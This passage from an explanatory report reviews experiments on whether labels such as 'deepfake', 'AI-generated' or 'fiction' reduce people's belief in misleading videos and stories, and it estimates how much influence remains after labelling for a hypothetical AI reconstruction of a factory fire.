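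One group read only the briefing, which is a cleaner baseline than a video with muffled sound. The others also watched a deepfake of under a minute, which the researchers described as a podcast clip that had surfaced on social media. In it, a woman says she saw the driver clearly and that it was Whittaker. Before the clip, half of the viewers saw a label for at least five seconds, warning that someone had flagged the clip as a deepfake and that what it showed was therefore "likely to be false".

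The label lowered belief in Whittaker's guilt in both experiments, but in every version people who saw the labelled clip still thought him guiltier than those who had only read the briefing. As with Carter, the label had more effect on whether people thought the video was fake than on what they concluded from it. Spearing and colleagues report the size of the effect as partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. For guilt it was 0.126 in the first experiment and 0.060 in the second, and for whether the clip was a deepfake it was 0.274 and 0.179.

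In the first experiment, the researchers also varied the speaker's accent to see whether a label works better when viewers have another reason to distrust her. They expected British participants to find her less credible with an Indian accent than with a British one. Instead, participants found her slightly more credible with the Indian accent, possibly because people notice the flaws in an artificial voice more easily when the accent is familiar. Among viewers who saw no label, those who suspected that the British-accented clip was fake tended to think Whittaker less guilty. The link was weaker and not statistically significant for the Indian-accented clip.

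In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with several fraud convictions. Discrediting her considerably reduced the clip's influence but did not make the label more effective. The label's effect on guilt ratings (partial eta squared) was 0.064 for the doctor and only 0.010 for the socialite.

The simplest explanation is that the two reasons for doubt overlap. A viewer who has already dismissed the witness as a fraudster has less belief left for a label to remove. This cannot fully explain the result, because much of the belief remained. Labelling the clip and discrediting the witness together removed only about half of the effect the clip had with a credible witness and no label.

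Spearing and colleagues show the group averages only in graphs, but their F statistics, which compare the differences between groups with the scatter within them, allow a rough estimate of R. When groups are of nearly equal size, the square roots of these statistics are proportional to the differences. The square roots are 7.9 for the label, 10.7 for the witness's credibility and 3.6 for their interaction. With a credible witness, the label's effect is therefore proportional to 7.9 + 3.6 = 11.5, and the combined effect of labelling and discrediting to 7.9 + 10.7 = 18.6. Together, labelling and discrediting removed about half of the clip's effect, and the label alone achieved 11.5/18.6, or about 62%, of that reduction. The label therefore removed about 31% of the clip's effect, so R is roughly 0.7. The same method gives an R of about 0.8 for the discredited witness.

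People who had read the label were still influenced by whether the woman was a doctor or a convicted fraudster. This should not matter if the clip is fake, because she never made the accusation. The gap between the two witnesses was about half as large among them as among people who had seen no label. Some may have doubted the label, which described the content only as "likely" to be false. Others may have accepted it but still weighed the accusation as if someone had made it.

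Spearing and colleagues think a gap in people's mental model of the event may explain why the accusation kept its influence. Someone drove the car, and only the deepfake named a driver. The label discredited that name without supplying another, much as the correction about the warehouse closet ruled out paint without offering another explanation. An experiment could test this idea with a label that also names the real driver.

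Discrediting the speaker would be a bad policy even if it had worked better, because the person in a deepfake is often its victim, and attacking her reputation would punish her for words she never said. Spearing and colleagues raise this concern and present the tactic as a way to study how people process warnings.

### Did participants misunderstand the task?

John Carter, Amelia Palmer and Christian Whittaker are fictional, and participants may well have realised this. The main objection to these experiments is that it is unclear what counts as evidence about a fictional person in a fictional deepfake.

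A participant who assumes that Carter is a character in a story invented by psychologists could understand "This video is a deepfake" in two ways. It could mean that somebody in the story forged the clip to frame Carter, in which case there is no evidence against him. Or it could mean that the psychologists used AI to produce the clip, just as a studio might use computer graphics, in which case Carter still took the bribe in the story. On the second reading, judging him guilty is not a mistake.

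Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out, but they offer two replies. The first is that people routinely judge fictional characters, and hardly anyone leaves a crime film believing that the murderer is innocent because the film is fiction. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection. Film audiences judge the murderer guilty because the film settles what happened in its story, and a participant on the second reading would treat the confession the same way.

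The researchers' other reply is that participants discussed the evidence in the scenario in their written explanations, and none expressed confusion about its fictional structure. This reply is only slightly stronger than the first. One answer the researchers use to illustrate their coding, "He admitted that he took the money", fits both readings equally well. People who took the label as a production note would have had no confusion to report.

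Other features of the experiments support the researchers more strongly. The explanation under the label stated that deepfakes show people saying things they did not say, which would be a strange way to describe an actor's performance. The label also lowered guilt ratings substantially, which means many participants must have thought it was relevant to whether Carter was guilty. In the hit-and-run study, participants learned about the crash from a written briefing before they watched a clip that had supposedly surfaced on social media. In that setting, "deepfake" would naturally be taken to mean that somebody had posted a forgery.

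The objection therefore weakens the estimates of R but doesn't fully explain them. Some participants probably took the label as a comment on the materials, but nobody knows how many. Researchers could find out by asking participants what they thought the label meant, for example whether they took it to mean that someone in the story had faked the confession.

### Real events and real politicians

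Experiments on real events avoid the problem because their questions have answers outside the experiment. Nash used a doctored photograph of the 2012 London Olympic torch relay, with a notice that it had been "Photoshopped", and told people to answer from their memory of the event. Most said they remembered it quite well.

A few people gave enormous estimates of the number of protesters, which made that result hard to interpret. Nash also calculated an effect size that extreme answers hardly influence, based on how often a person from one group gives a higher estimate than a person from another. This measure gives an R of 0.58, between the 0.17 from the medians and the 0.75 from the averages.

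Two other questions used five-point scales, which don't allow enormous answers. People who saw the doctored photograph thought the relay had gone less smoothly and the police had controlled the crowds less successfully. The notice made little difference to either belief (R was 0.74 and 0.79). Both beliefs go beyond what the picture shows, since a single photograph of riot police doesn't establish how an entire relay went. On the other six questions, including those about injuries and property damage, even the unlabelled fake had no clear effect.

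These values may be too high because Nash's comparison group saw the genuine photograph. Its cheering crowd and jubilant runner could have made the event seem more peaceful than people would otherwise have assumed.

| Experiment | Label | What people judged | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Lewandowsky, bribe | General warning | Carter's guilt | 0.42 (ratings), 0.68 (share relying on the video) |
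| Clark and Lewandowsky, bribe | Item-level, "deepfake" | Carter's guilt | 0.37 (ratings), 0.48 (share relying on the video) |
| Spearing and colleagues, credible witness | Item-level, "deepfake" | Whittaker's guilt | about 0.7 |
| Spearing and colleagues, discredited witness | Item-level, "deepfake" | Whittaker's guilt | about 0.8 |
| Nash, torch relay | Item-level, "Photoshopped" | Number of protesters | 0.17 (medians), 0.58 (effect sizes), 0.75 (averages) |
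| Nash, torch relay | Item-level, "Photoshopped" | How smoothly the relay went | 0.74 |
| Nash, torch relay | Item-level, "Photoshopped" | Success of the police | 0.79 |

Averaging these values would be a mistake because the questions, labels and baselines differ. Still, the well-known bribery experiment produced some of the lowest figures, and in the much larger hit-and-run study the label appears to remove less than a third of the effect. For an item-level label, a reasonable guess for R immediately after viewing is probably between 0.4 and 0.8.

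A week-long study in the United States and the Netherlands used deepfakes of real politicians and measured their reputations as well as viewers' beliefs. Michael Hameleers and three colleagues published it as *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026) describes the experiment, which involved more than 3,000 adults in 2021. Some of the Americans saw a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi, then a leading Democrat in Congress, apparently sympathising with the people who had stormed the Capitol. Some Dutch participants saw one of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, delivering an anti-immigrant monologue. Other participants watched genuine speeches.

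Participants found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, presumably because the words were so out of character. Their opinions of both politicians fell anyway, most sharply among previous supporters. Some participants then read a fact-check that refuted the fake statements point by point. This lowered belief in the videos further but did not restore their opinions of the politicians. A general warning before the video, in the form of media literacy tips, had almost no effect.

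The damage had largely faded by the end of the week, and it did not spread to political opinions in general. The Americans who watched the fake Pelosi video, for example, did not become more sympathetic to the riot. Fact-checks undid more of the damage in other research on invented scandals, so their failure here may be partly due to these particular videos.

*Beyond Credibility* (2025) reports another experiment, with 802 people, in which viewers rated a deepfake of a politician low on credibility, but it still left them with a false belief and a worse opinion of the politician. The review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* also describes research in which deepfakes damaged attitudes to politicians without seeming credible. However, it found only eight studies showing a measurable effect of deepfakes on beliefs, so the evidence is still limited.

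This means that asking viewers of a reconstruction only about the facts may miss part of the harm. A viewer of the Eastmere video might learn that nobody recorded what the foreman said. She might then correctly answer that his order to keep working was invented, but still think worse of the company than someone who never heard the order. A study of labels should therefore ask what viewers think of those involved, as well as what they believe happened.

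### How far is a false accusation from a reconstruction?

Few, if any, experiments seem to have tested labelled AI reconstructions of real events. Two studies are somewhat more relevant than those using accusation videos, because they cover AI-generated video more generally. In *From AI labels to trust*, an AI label made videos seem less authentic but did not directly change viewers' trust, perception of risk or willingness to share. *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* reports much the same for authenticity, trust and sharing. Both results resemble those of the deepfake experiments, where people accepted the label more readily than they acted on it. But trust in a video is a much vaguer measure than belief in one of its details, so R can't be calculated from either study.

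The accusation experiments do measure belief in a specific claim, but everything that matters in the bribery video is false, so a viewer who accepts the label can simply ignore the clip. Ignoring the Eastmere video would mean discarding its documented facts too, so many viewers will probably keep every detail instead. This is a reason to expect a higher R for reconstructions.

The two kinds of video also persuade people in different ways. Carter's confession is strong evidence only if Carter really made it, so a label that exposes the forgery undermines the reason for believing it. The viewer of a reconstruction often knows that she isn't watching the event itself. She believes in the door because she trusts the film-makers to have found out what happened, and learning that they used AI gives her little reason to stop trusting them. She may take "AI-generated" to mean only that the film-makers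 had a small budget, whereas "deepfake" suggests that somebody intended to deceive her.

Other differences suggest that invented details in a reconstruction would influence viewers less than the deepfakes did. Each deepfake centred on its accusation, and the researchers asked about it directly. A crate that appears for two seconds in a corridor may barely change what people believe, even without a label. A documentary may also include interviews and documents that correct a false impression, while Carter's viewers had no other evidence. Few viewers will feel as strongly about a fire door as a politician's supporters feel about an apparent betrayal.

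Conditions in the experiments were unusually good for labels. Participants read the notice before the video started, for at least five seconds in the hit-and-run study, and answered within minutes. A viewer at home may look away while the notice is on screen or start watching after it has gone. In this respect, the results probably underestimate how much a labelled video still influences viewers.

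The main objection to the deepfake experiments is that some participants may have taken the label as a note about how the researchers made the clip, not about whether the events in it happened. That is a misunderstanding if the clip is a forged confession, but it is the correct reading of "AI-generated" on a reconstruction made in good faith. A viewer who understands the label on a reconstruction therefore still has no reason to doubt that the door was open.

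## Do people learn false facts from stories and films they know are dramatised?

People who read a novel or watch a costume drama know that parts of it are invented, but they seldom know which parts. The viewer of the Eastmere video is in the same position once she has read and accepted an "AI-generated" label. Experiments on fiction therefore show whether people believe invented details when they know that some details are invented. They fit her case better than experiments on forged confessions because stories and history films, like the video, mix true details with false ones.

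### Errors planted in stories

To test whether people learn false facts from fiction, psychologists write short stories whose characters make claims about the real world. In one version of a story, a character calls Moscow the capital of Russia. In another he calls St Petersburg the capital, and in a third he mentions the capital without naming it. Readers then spend a few minutes on an unrelated puzzle before taking a general-knowledge test that includes, among many other questions, one about the capital of Russia. The version that names no city shows how often people give the wrong answer without having read it in the story, which is the comparison needed for residual influence (R).

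In *Learning Facts From Fiction* (2003), Marsh, Meade and Roediger used this method in three experiments. Readers used the stories' errors to answer the questions, and did so more often if they had read the stories repeatedly. They were aware of drawing on the stories, but reading a false fact also made them more likely to believe they had known it before the experiment, even when people rarely give that answer without having read the story.

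Later experiments with the same method, published in 2022, show how large the effect can be. In the first, 72 students read two stories that together mentioned 24 facts. Each student saw a third of the facts stated correctly, a third stated falsely and a third with the answer left out. The students took a test with instructions not to guess.

| What the story contained | Students gave the false answer | Students gave the correct answer |
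|---|---|---|
| The false fact | 36.5% | 21.2% |
| No answer | 4.6% | 30.6% |
| The true fact | 3.5% | 51.4% |

Students gave a false answer about eight times as often when an obviously fictional story had mentioned it once. The mention also cut correct answers by nearly a third, so some of the students it misled would otherwise have answered correctly.

Already knowing a fact gives people little protection against errors about it in a story. *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013) reports an experiment in which people answered general-knowledge questions before reading stories that contained factual errors. The errors misled them as often about facts they had known as about facts they had not. They were misled even about facts they had earlier answered correctly with the highest level of confidence.

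Plausibility seems to matter more. For the master's thesis *Facts from Fiction*, Houts (2021) wrote stories containing subtle false claims, such as that Saturn is the largest planet, and blatant ones, such as that Pluto is. Students repeated the subtle ones more often. An invented detail such as a propped-open fire door is very easy to believe.

### Warnings, easier texts and red type

In *Learning errors from fiction*, Marsh and Fazio (2006) tried to make readers more careful. They first gave a general warning, either before or after reading, that the stories contained errors. The warning did not reduce readers' reliance on the errors in either case.

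Marsh and Fazio tested whether following the plot left readers with too little attention to check facts. They warned all the readers and wrote the stories at two levels of difficulty, suitable for American pupils of about 12 and about 18. The easier stories should have left university students with plenty of attention, but the errors still misled them.

In a third experiment, readers pressed a key whenever they noticed an error. This reduced the effect but did not remove it, and readers still repeated about 5% of the errors they had spotted (Dreyer, 2013, *Research Bulletin*). People can evidently check a story for errors, but a warning at the start did not get them to do so, and they needed a task that reminded them throughout.

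*Reducing reliance on inaccurate information* (Rapp, Hinze and colleagues, 2013) reviews several other failed attempts to protect readers from errors in stories. Presenting stories more slowly or having people read them more than once didn't help, and sometimes made readers rely on the errors more. Lack of time to think therefore doesn't seem to be the main problem, and extra time probably helps only people who have a reason to use it to check facts.

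The most worrying result for labels on individual details comes from Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*. They printed some phrases in red so that readers didn't have to search for the facts, only decide whether each one was correct. Readers were then more likely to repeat an error if it had appeared in red, even if it contradicted a well-known fact.

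This does not mean that pointing out an invented detail makes people believe it, because the red type marked a phrase for readers to evaluate without identifying it as false. A reader who noticed the phrase but did not decide whether it was true had only paid extra attention to an error. Rapp and colleagues blur this distinction when they cite the experiment as a case of clearly identifying false information.

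In the Brussels experiments with crime reports, red type meant "false", but some existing labels are closer to Eslick's version, which meant only "evaluate this". If the letters "AI" appeared on the Eastmere video only during the shot of the corridor, they would draw the viewer's attention to the door without telling her whether anyone had propped it open. Such a mark might well do more harm than no mark, although nobody can be sure of this from an experiment on printed stories.

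### Checking a story against what you know

Rapp and colleagues found a task that helped considerably. They used a 19-page story about a kidnapping in which the characters discuss everyday topics and make true or false claims about them, for example that seat belts save lives or that they don't. In a separate group of students, an average of 92% had picked the true version of each claim, so the story's readers generally knew the correct answers already. After reading the story, students judged whether statements were true "in everyday life". That wording makes it difficult to argue that those who made mistakes were only reporting what the story had said.

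Students who simply read the story misjudged 29.4% of the statements when they had read the false version of the claim and 14.5% when they had read the true version. Another group, who read a detective story that mentioned none of the topics, also misjudged 14.5%. Reading false claims therefore doubled the error rate, but reading true claims did not lower it.

In the next experiment, students corrected anything they thought was wrong as they read the kidnapping story. They misjudged 18.5% of the statements after reading false claims. With the detective-story group as the baseline, R is (18.5 − 14.5)/(29.4 − 14.5), or about 0.27. Each group had only 28 students, and the statistical evidence for a difference between correcting and just reading was mixed.

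In a final experiment, which gave a clearer answer, the researchers randomly assigned 96 students to read the story, correct its errors or highlight them. They also deleted the characters' arguments for their claims, in case those had made the errors unusually persuasive.

| Task while reading | Mistakes after false claims | Mistakes after true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 19.5% | 9.4% |
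| Correcting errors | 8.6% | 10.2% |
| Highlighting errors | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Both tasks closed the gap between false and true claims. Highlighting helped students about as much as writing out the truth.

The tasks helped only with errors that students noticed. Those who corrected the text later misjudged 4.0% of the statements whose false versions they had marked, against 26.8% of those they had missed. For the highlighting group, the figures were 2.4% and 22.6%. Some of this difference must come from what students already knew, because someone who is certain that seat belts save lives is more likely both to mark a false claim about them and to judge the statement correctly later. Even so, reading critically did not protect students from the errors they missed, which misled them about as much as they misled people who were reading normally.

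Eslick's readers and those with the highlighter both ended up with a page of coloured phrases, but only those with the highlighter had already judged the phrases to be wrong. The Eastmere viewer knows too little about the factory to make that judgement. If that judgement is what protects people, the label has to tell viewers which details are wrong.

### Narrators with bad memories

A label can also work by making people trust the source less. The 2022 experiments tested this by changing the narrator. In the first experiment, each student read one story told by a studious or thoughtful narrator with an excellent memory and another told by a careless or odd narrator who admitted to forgetting things. Students repeated 40.6% of the reliable narrator's errors and 32.3% of the unreliable narrator's.

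The second experiment made the difference in the narrator's credibility much more obvious. A full-page introduction described the narrator, Wanda, either as intelligent with an excellent memory or as absent-minded and inclined to leave out or invent details. She then reminded readers of these traits throughout the story. The 52 students repeated 53.4% of the errors when Wanda was credible and 39.4% when she was not. In a third experiment, 105 students judged statements true or false as fast as they could. They accepted 70.9% of the credible Wanda's errors and 57.6% of the unreliable Wanda's.

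An introduction saying that the narrator invents details is close to a general warning, so it is reasonable to calculate a rough R for it.

| Experiment | Baseline for people who had not read the error | R with an unreliable narrator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6%, from stories that left out the answer | 0.77 |
| 2 | 2.2%, from stories that gave the true answer | 0.73 |
| 3 | 41.9%, for other false statements that were not in the story | 0.54 |

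The last value is the least certain because its baseline uses different facts. All three fall within the range that seemed likely for item-level labels on deepfakes. However, students still partly trusted the unreliable narrators. In the second experiment, they rated their trust in the non-credible Wanda at 3.3 out of 7 and in the credible one at 5.1. A narrator they did not trust at all might have influenced them less.

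Almost all of the difference in the first experiment came from a story about a medical student. Participants repeated her errors on the test 13.9 percentage points more often when she was diligent than when she was careless. In the other story, about a sea voyage, the difference was 2.8 points. The two versions of the medical student differed in how much she was likely to know, while the two versions of the sailor differed mostly in personality. With only two stories, this pattern could be due to chance. But if this explanation is right, people discount a source mainly when they doubt its expertise, and an "AI-generated" label gives them little reason to doubt it.

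Houts found a different pattern. In his stories, the narrator established a reputation by first making two true statements or two absurd ones, such as that the Pilgrims sailed on the *Titanic*. The absurd statements made students less likely to learn a true fact that came later, but did not clearly make them less likely to learn a false one. This suggests that distrust can lead readers to reject true details without protecting them from false ones. The results may differ because the 2022 stories spelled out the narrator's faults, while Houts left readers to infer them.

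### Knowing the source and failing to use it

Forgetting the source does not seem to be the only reason people repeat errors from stories, so a more memorable label might not solve the problem. In Fazio and Marsh (2008), *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories*, children in their early school years listened to stories with true and false facts. Only the older children repeated the errors on a later test, although they were better than the younger ones at remembering the source. The students in the 2003 experiments likewise knew that they were using the stories.

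Marsh and Yang (2017), in *Believing Things That Are Not True*, argue that people often remember information about a source but fail to use it. They describe an experiment in which students suggested ways to improve their university. A week later, some students identified each idea on a list as their own, somebody else's or new. They seldom claimed another person's idea. Other students were asked only for new suggestions, and they presented old ideas as new much more often. They were probably no worse at remembering the source, but nothing in their task made them think about it.

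If asked where she saw the door, the Eastmere viewer might likewise correctly name the AI video, but she might not think of the video when explaining why the fire spread.

The feeling of having learned something from a particular story also fades. In *Fact learning*, people said whether they remembered reading each answer or just knew it. After two days, they described more of the information from the stories as something they just knew. A viewer who feels that she just knows a detail has no obvious reason to try to remember whether it came with a label.

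### History films with the errors pointed out

Hollywood films about real events are the closest older equivalent of a labelled reconstruction. In *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning* (Butler, Zaromb and colleagues, 2009), students watched clips from such films and read short, entirely accurate texts about the same events. Each clip lasted about five minutes and contained one detail that agreed with the text and one that contradicted it (Jarrett, 2009, *Movies like Elizabeth I can help students learn history*).

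Washington University in St. Louis' *Historical movies help students learn* lists the errors in nine films. In *Tombstone*, the gambler Doc Holliday shoots Johnny Ringo, but Holliday was in a Colorado courtroom the day Ringo died. *Amistad* shows Cinque, who led a revolt on a slave ship, sitting in shackles before the Supreme Court, when he was actually in prison in Connecticut. In *U-571*, American sailors set out to seize a German Enigma coding machine, but it was the British navy that captured enough Enigma material to break the code.

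Before a clip, students received no warning, a general warning that popular films may contain inaccuracies, or a specific warning. *Benefits and Perils of Using Movies in Education* (Kuepper-Tetzel, 2016) reports that the specific warning described the particular error and corrected it. A week later, the students took a test on the texts.

Watching the films improved students' recall of the details they got right by about 50% compared with reading the text alone, but it also led students to misremember the details the films got wrong. According to a summary reposted in Another Think Coming's *DiigoNotes* (2010), between a third and a half of answers were based on the film's error. Kuepper-Tetzel reports that students were three times as likely to remember the film's version as the correct one. Many were confident about their wrong answers, and some thought they had read them in the text.

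The three kinds of warning produced very different results:

| Warning before the clip | Answers based on the film's error a week later | Approximate R |
|---|---|---|
| None | Between a third and a half | 1, by definition |
| General | About as many as with no warning | Close to 1 |
| Detail-level, with correction | Far fewer | Low, possibly 0 |

Live Science's *Students Recall More Hollywood than History* reports that the general warning was about as useful as no warning. Accounts differ on how well the detail-level warning worked. Butler says in the university's press release that it "completely negated" the effect, and Jarrett writes that it eradicated the errors. The published paper's abstract makes the weaker claim that the warning "substantially reduced" the effect.

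The abstract's wording is safer because, with 54 students in each of two experiments, a small remaining effect could easily go undetected. For choosing a label, however, the difference between an R of 0 and an R of 0.2 matters much less than the fact that the general warning left R near 1.

That failure contrasts with the bribery deepfake, where a general warning about deepfakes removed more than half of the video's effect. The most important of several differences is probably that people who distrusted the bribery video had one accusation to doubt, while those who distrusted the *Tombstone* clip had to pick out one error from five minutes of plausible detail. The history students also had a week to forget the warning, whereas the people who saw the deepfake answered within minutes. A reconstruction watched at home is more like the *Tombstone* clip in both respects.

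Butler and colleagues gave students a general warning that films like these can get facts wrong. An "AI-generated" label may be even less useful than that warning, because it doesn't mention errors.

### Why did the detailed warning work?

The detail-level warning identified the error, said it was wrong and gave the correct version. The experiment does not show which of these was responsible for its effect. Scientific American's *We're Only Human* suggests that students tagged the information as false in memory, and so remembered that the film's version differed from the truth. Gander and colleagues propose a similar direct link between a detail and the idea of fiction. The tagging explanation also fits the highlighter results, in which readers did best on errors they had judged false themselves.

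The warning may instead have worked by repeating the right answer. Students saw the correct version in both the text and the warning, but the false version only once, in the film. If repetition explains the result, it is weaker evidence for labels themselves, and a label that merely denied the film's version would be much less effective. Comparing this warning with one that left out the correction would help to decide between these explanations.

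The results are also harder to interpret because the test asked about the texts. A student who answered that Holliday shot Ringo had confused the film with the text, but may not have believed the film. Ideally, the researchers would also have asked what students thought really happened. The students' confidence suggests that many did believe Holliday shot Ringo, and those who thought they had read it in an accurate text had good reason to.

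### Asking viewers to find the errors

Teachers sometimes show a historical film and ask the class to find its mistakes. In a second paper, *Using popular films to enhance classroom learning*, Umanath, Butler and Marsh (2012) tested whether this exercise keeps students from learning the errors. As before, people studied accurate texts and watched clips that each contradicted the texts on one point. The researchers told some of them to look out for inaccuracies.

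Looking for errors did not reduce the number that people later repeated, mainly because they missed many of them. According to Kuepper-Tetzel, viewers detected only 35% of the errors, even though the experiment included texts that contradicted every one. Readers in the two editing experiments by Rapp and colleagues caught between half and two-thirds of the false claims, but those claims concerned common knowledge, such as seat belts. Viewers also sometimes repeated errors that they had spotted.

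Viewers repeated substantially fewer errors when the researchers told them what the errors were. This strongly supports naming the invented detail, because these students were already watching as critically as they could. A notice to "watch critically" only encourages viewers to do what the students tried and mostly failed to do. The Eastmere viewer would presumably do even worse, with no accurate text to compare the video against.

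### How far do these results apply to reconstructions?

Most of the participants were students, who may read and watch differently from other people. But the older children also learned errors from fiction, as did healthy older adults in Marsh, Balota and Roediger's *Learning facts from fiction*, so the basic effect seems unlikely to be limited to students. It is less clear whether detail-level warnings would work as well for a tired audience at home, since the students in the laboratory were given the warning directly and had little else to do but read it.

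The small number of films is a more serious weakness, because nine clips cannot represent every way a film can depart from the record. The two stories with unreliable narrators show how much a result can depend on the material. The clips also featured recognisable actors in expensive costumes, whereas a reconstruction that looks like archive footage gives viewers fewer reminders that they are watching a performance. Rapp and colleagues mention that readers pick up fewer errors from stories with a fantasy or science-fiction setting than from stories set in familiar places. If a story's distance from the real world protects people from learning its errors, realistic AI video reduces that protection.

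The planted errors in the story experiments were mostly trivia that didn't affect the plot, such as the wrong capital for Russia. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* points out that readers building a mental model of a story may be less likely to remember such peripheral details. But the propped-open door explains why the fire spread, so a viewer who follows the story is likely to remember it. These experiments may therefore underestimate how often people would pick it up.

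The biggest difference is that researchers chose errors with known corrections. Russia's capital is easy to check, and a courtroom record places Doc Holliday in Colorado. A label can't correct the foreman's sentence at Eastmere because there is no known true version. Going by the warehouse experiments, a label that can only state that nobody knows will probably be less effective than the one in the film experiments.

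Two of the nine films come closer to the Eastmere problem. *Marie Antoinette* shows a mob attacking Versailles and falling silent when the queen appears on the balcony. Historians know of no such moment and think it very unlikely. *Amadeus* portrays Mozart as childish and vulgar, although there is no evidence that he behaved that way in public. Someone correcting the films can at least say that Mozart is thought to have had impeccable manners in front of royalty, but can say little about the silent mob except that nobody recorded it.

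If warnings about the silent mob had worked as well as warnings about Johnny Ringo, that would be good evidence that a label can work without a correction. One film is far too few for that comparison, but a larger study would be simple to run. Researchers could tell some viewers of a reconstruction that the fire door was shut and tell others only that there is no record of its position, then ask everyone a week later why the fire spread.

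## Does calling a story fiction or AI-made weaken its power to persuade?

The viewer of the Eastmere video may forget the false detail of the propped-open door but keep a broader belief, such as that the company was to blame for the fire or that factory owners in the 1970s cared little about safety.

Psychologists call the effect of stories on people's beliefs narrative persuasion. In their experiments, they usually ask about the world outside the story. For example, people might read about a psychiatric patient who commits a murder, then rate how dangerous psychiatric patients are. A single case is weak evidence about psychiatric patients in general, even if it really happened. This is a reason to expect labels to have little effect, because if a story changed people's minds without giving them much evidence, learning that it was made up takes little evidence away.

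### The same text with different labels

Researchers isolate the effect of a label by giving everyone the same text and changing only the accompanying description. Strange and Leung (1999), in *How anecdotal accounts in news and in fiction can influence judgments*, used two accounts of a teenager planning to drop out of high school. One emphasised the problems of his inner-city school, and the other his own emotional and motivational problems. Each of the 95 participants read either one account, presented as news or as fiction, or no story.

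Both the news and the fiction influenced what people thought caused the dropout problem across the United States and how to solve it. The accounts had more influence when they reminded readers of something from their own lives or from the media. A fiction label can't do much about that, because the memory a story brings back may be real. The question of blame at Eastmere is similar, since a video could direct attention to the managers or to a careless worker.

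A label can also change how carefully people read. Green, Garst and colleagues (2006), in *Fact versus fiction labeling*, gave 392 students a speech containing strong or weak arguments and described it as a real event or a dramatic creation. Students who don't usually enjoy effortful thinking scrutinised the speech more when they thought it was real, unless the researchers had stressed that its subject affected the students personally. But the "fact" label did not make the speech more persuasive. One possible reason is that people trust a speech less when it is called a drama but also check it less, and these effects offset each other.

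Calling a story "news" or "fiction" changes more than whether people think it is true, because they expect a newspaper and a novel to have different styles and read them for different reasons. Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017), in *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, avoided this problem by introducing short stories to 1,742 people as either fictional or based on true events. They found no evidence that the description affected how absorbed readers became or how well they remembered the events. They did not measure persuasion, but their result suggests that a viewer who reads "dramatisation" at the start of the Eastmere video may watch the worker go back into the fire just as anxiously as one who doesn't.

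### "Fiction" and "fake"

Readers may ignore a fiction label because they know that novels contain plenty of true information, which makes the label a weak denial. Earlier researchers introduced a story as a dream, which made no difference either, but dreams can also reflect real life. Appel and Malečkar, in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion* (2012), therefore tested a much stronger denial by telling some readers that the story was a lie.

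In an initial survey about different kinds of story, 135 students considered news the most trustworthy, fiction less so and fake stories the least. They expected fiction to be the most absorbing and fake stories the least. This makes it unlikely that labels failed in earlier experiments simply because people didn't understand them.

In the main experiment, 186 members of a British online panel read one of two stories. In "Murder at the Mall", a man stabs a child to death, and the ending reveals that he is a psychiatric patient who has attacked people before. The comparison group read an unrelated story. A "non-fiction" notice described the murder story as a magazine article about events in October 2005. A "fiction" notice called it a short story and said that any resemblance to real people was coincidental. A "fake" notice said that its author had claimed the story was true but later admitted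 lying. Everyone then rated statements about psychiatric patients, including one on whether those in an institution should be allowed out during the day.

Every version of the murder story was labelled, but the "non-fiction" version can stand in for an unlabelled one when estimating residual influence (R), because its readers had no reason to doubt that the murder had happened.

| Story and notice | Belief that psychiatric patients are dangerous (1–7) | Absorption in the story (1–7) | Approximate R |
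|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated story | 3.90 | 4.06 | 0, by definition |
| Murder story, "non-fiction" | 4.79 | 4.41 | 1, by definition |
| Murder story, "fiction" | 4.94 | 4.28 | 1.17 |
| Murder story, "fake" | 4.46 | 3.85 | 0.63 |

The fiction notice did not reduce the story's influence. The notice calling it fake seems to have reduced that influence by about a third, but the estimate is uncertain because the difference between "fake" and "non-fiction" was not statistically significant overall. The difference was significant only among people who enjoy thinking hard, which suggests the notice mattered most to readers inclined to consider what it implied.

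The difference between the "fiction" and "fake" groups was statistically significant, even though both notices meant that the murder had never happened. If readers had cared only about that, the two groups should have given similar answers. Appel and Malečkar attribute the difference to transportation (absorption in the story), which was lower among readers of the "fake" version. When they took absorption into account, the gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.30 points and was no longer statistically significant.

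This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The confidence interval for the part of the gap that absorption explains runs from 0.008 to 0.447, so it barely excludes zero. The researchers also measured absorption without manipulating it, so resentment of the author's lie might have caused readers both to report less absorption and to reject the message of his story.

For the Eastmere video, the label "dramatisation" resembles the fiction notice because it names a respectable form that audiences know and enjoy, while "fabricated" resembles the fake notice because it implies that someone meant to deceive. The experiment suggests that "fabricated" would weaken the video's influence more and that "dramatisation" might not weaken it at all.

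The experiment does not show that the word "dramatisation" or "fabricated" would have this effect. Nobody in it read either word, and the results come from a single printed story about an unusually emotive subject. The fake notice also included an account of the author's confession, which one word on a screen can't provide. Film-makers who openly stage a scene haven't lied to anyone, so "fabricated" would often be unfair to them. It would also be inaccurate for a video that gets the date of the fire and the number of injured people right.

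### Learning about the deception afterwards

People sometimes learn that a story is false only after reading it. Green and Donahue (2011) studied this in *Persistence of belief change in the face of deception*, using 160 participants and a story related to drug addiction. Some readers thought from the start that the story was fiction. Others thought it was factual, and the researchers later told some of them it was inaccurate because of either an honest mistake or deliberate deception. A comparison group read no story.

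The story changed beliefs in every group that read it. Readers who learned of the deception thought much less of the author, but they did not correct the beliefs they had taken from the story, and their opinions of its characters stayed the same. The viewer of the Eastmere video might likewise lose respect for the film-makers but still blame the managers.

The researchers also asked people to circle parts of the story that seemed false to them. Their answers suggest they were trying to correct for the inaccuracies but did not know how. Like the students who watched history films after a general warning, they had to guess which parts to reject.

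The story affected beliefs closely related to its plot, such as whether people in a neighbourhood can lead someone to take hard drugs, but not general sympathy for drug users or views on whether to legalise drugs. A reconstruction of the fire may similarly change what viewers think of the company without affecting their views on labour law.

### How persuasive are stories in general?

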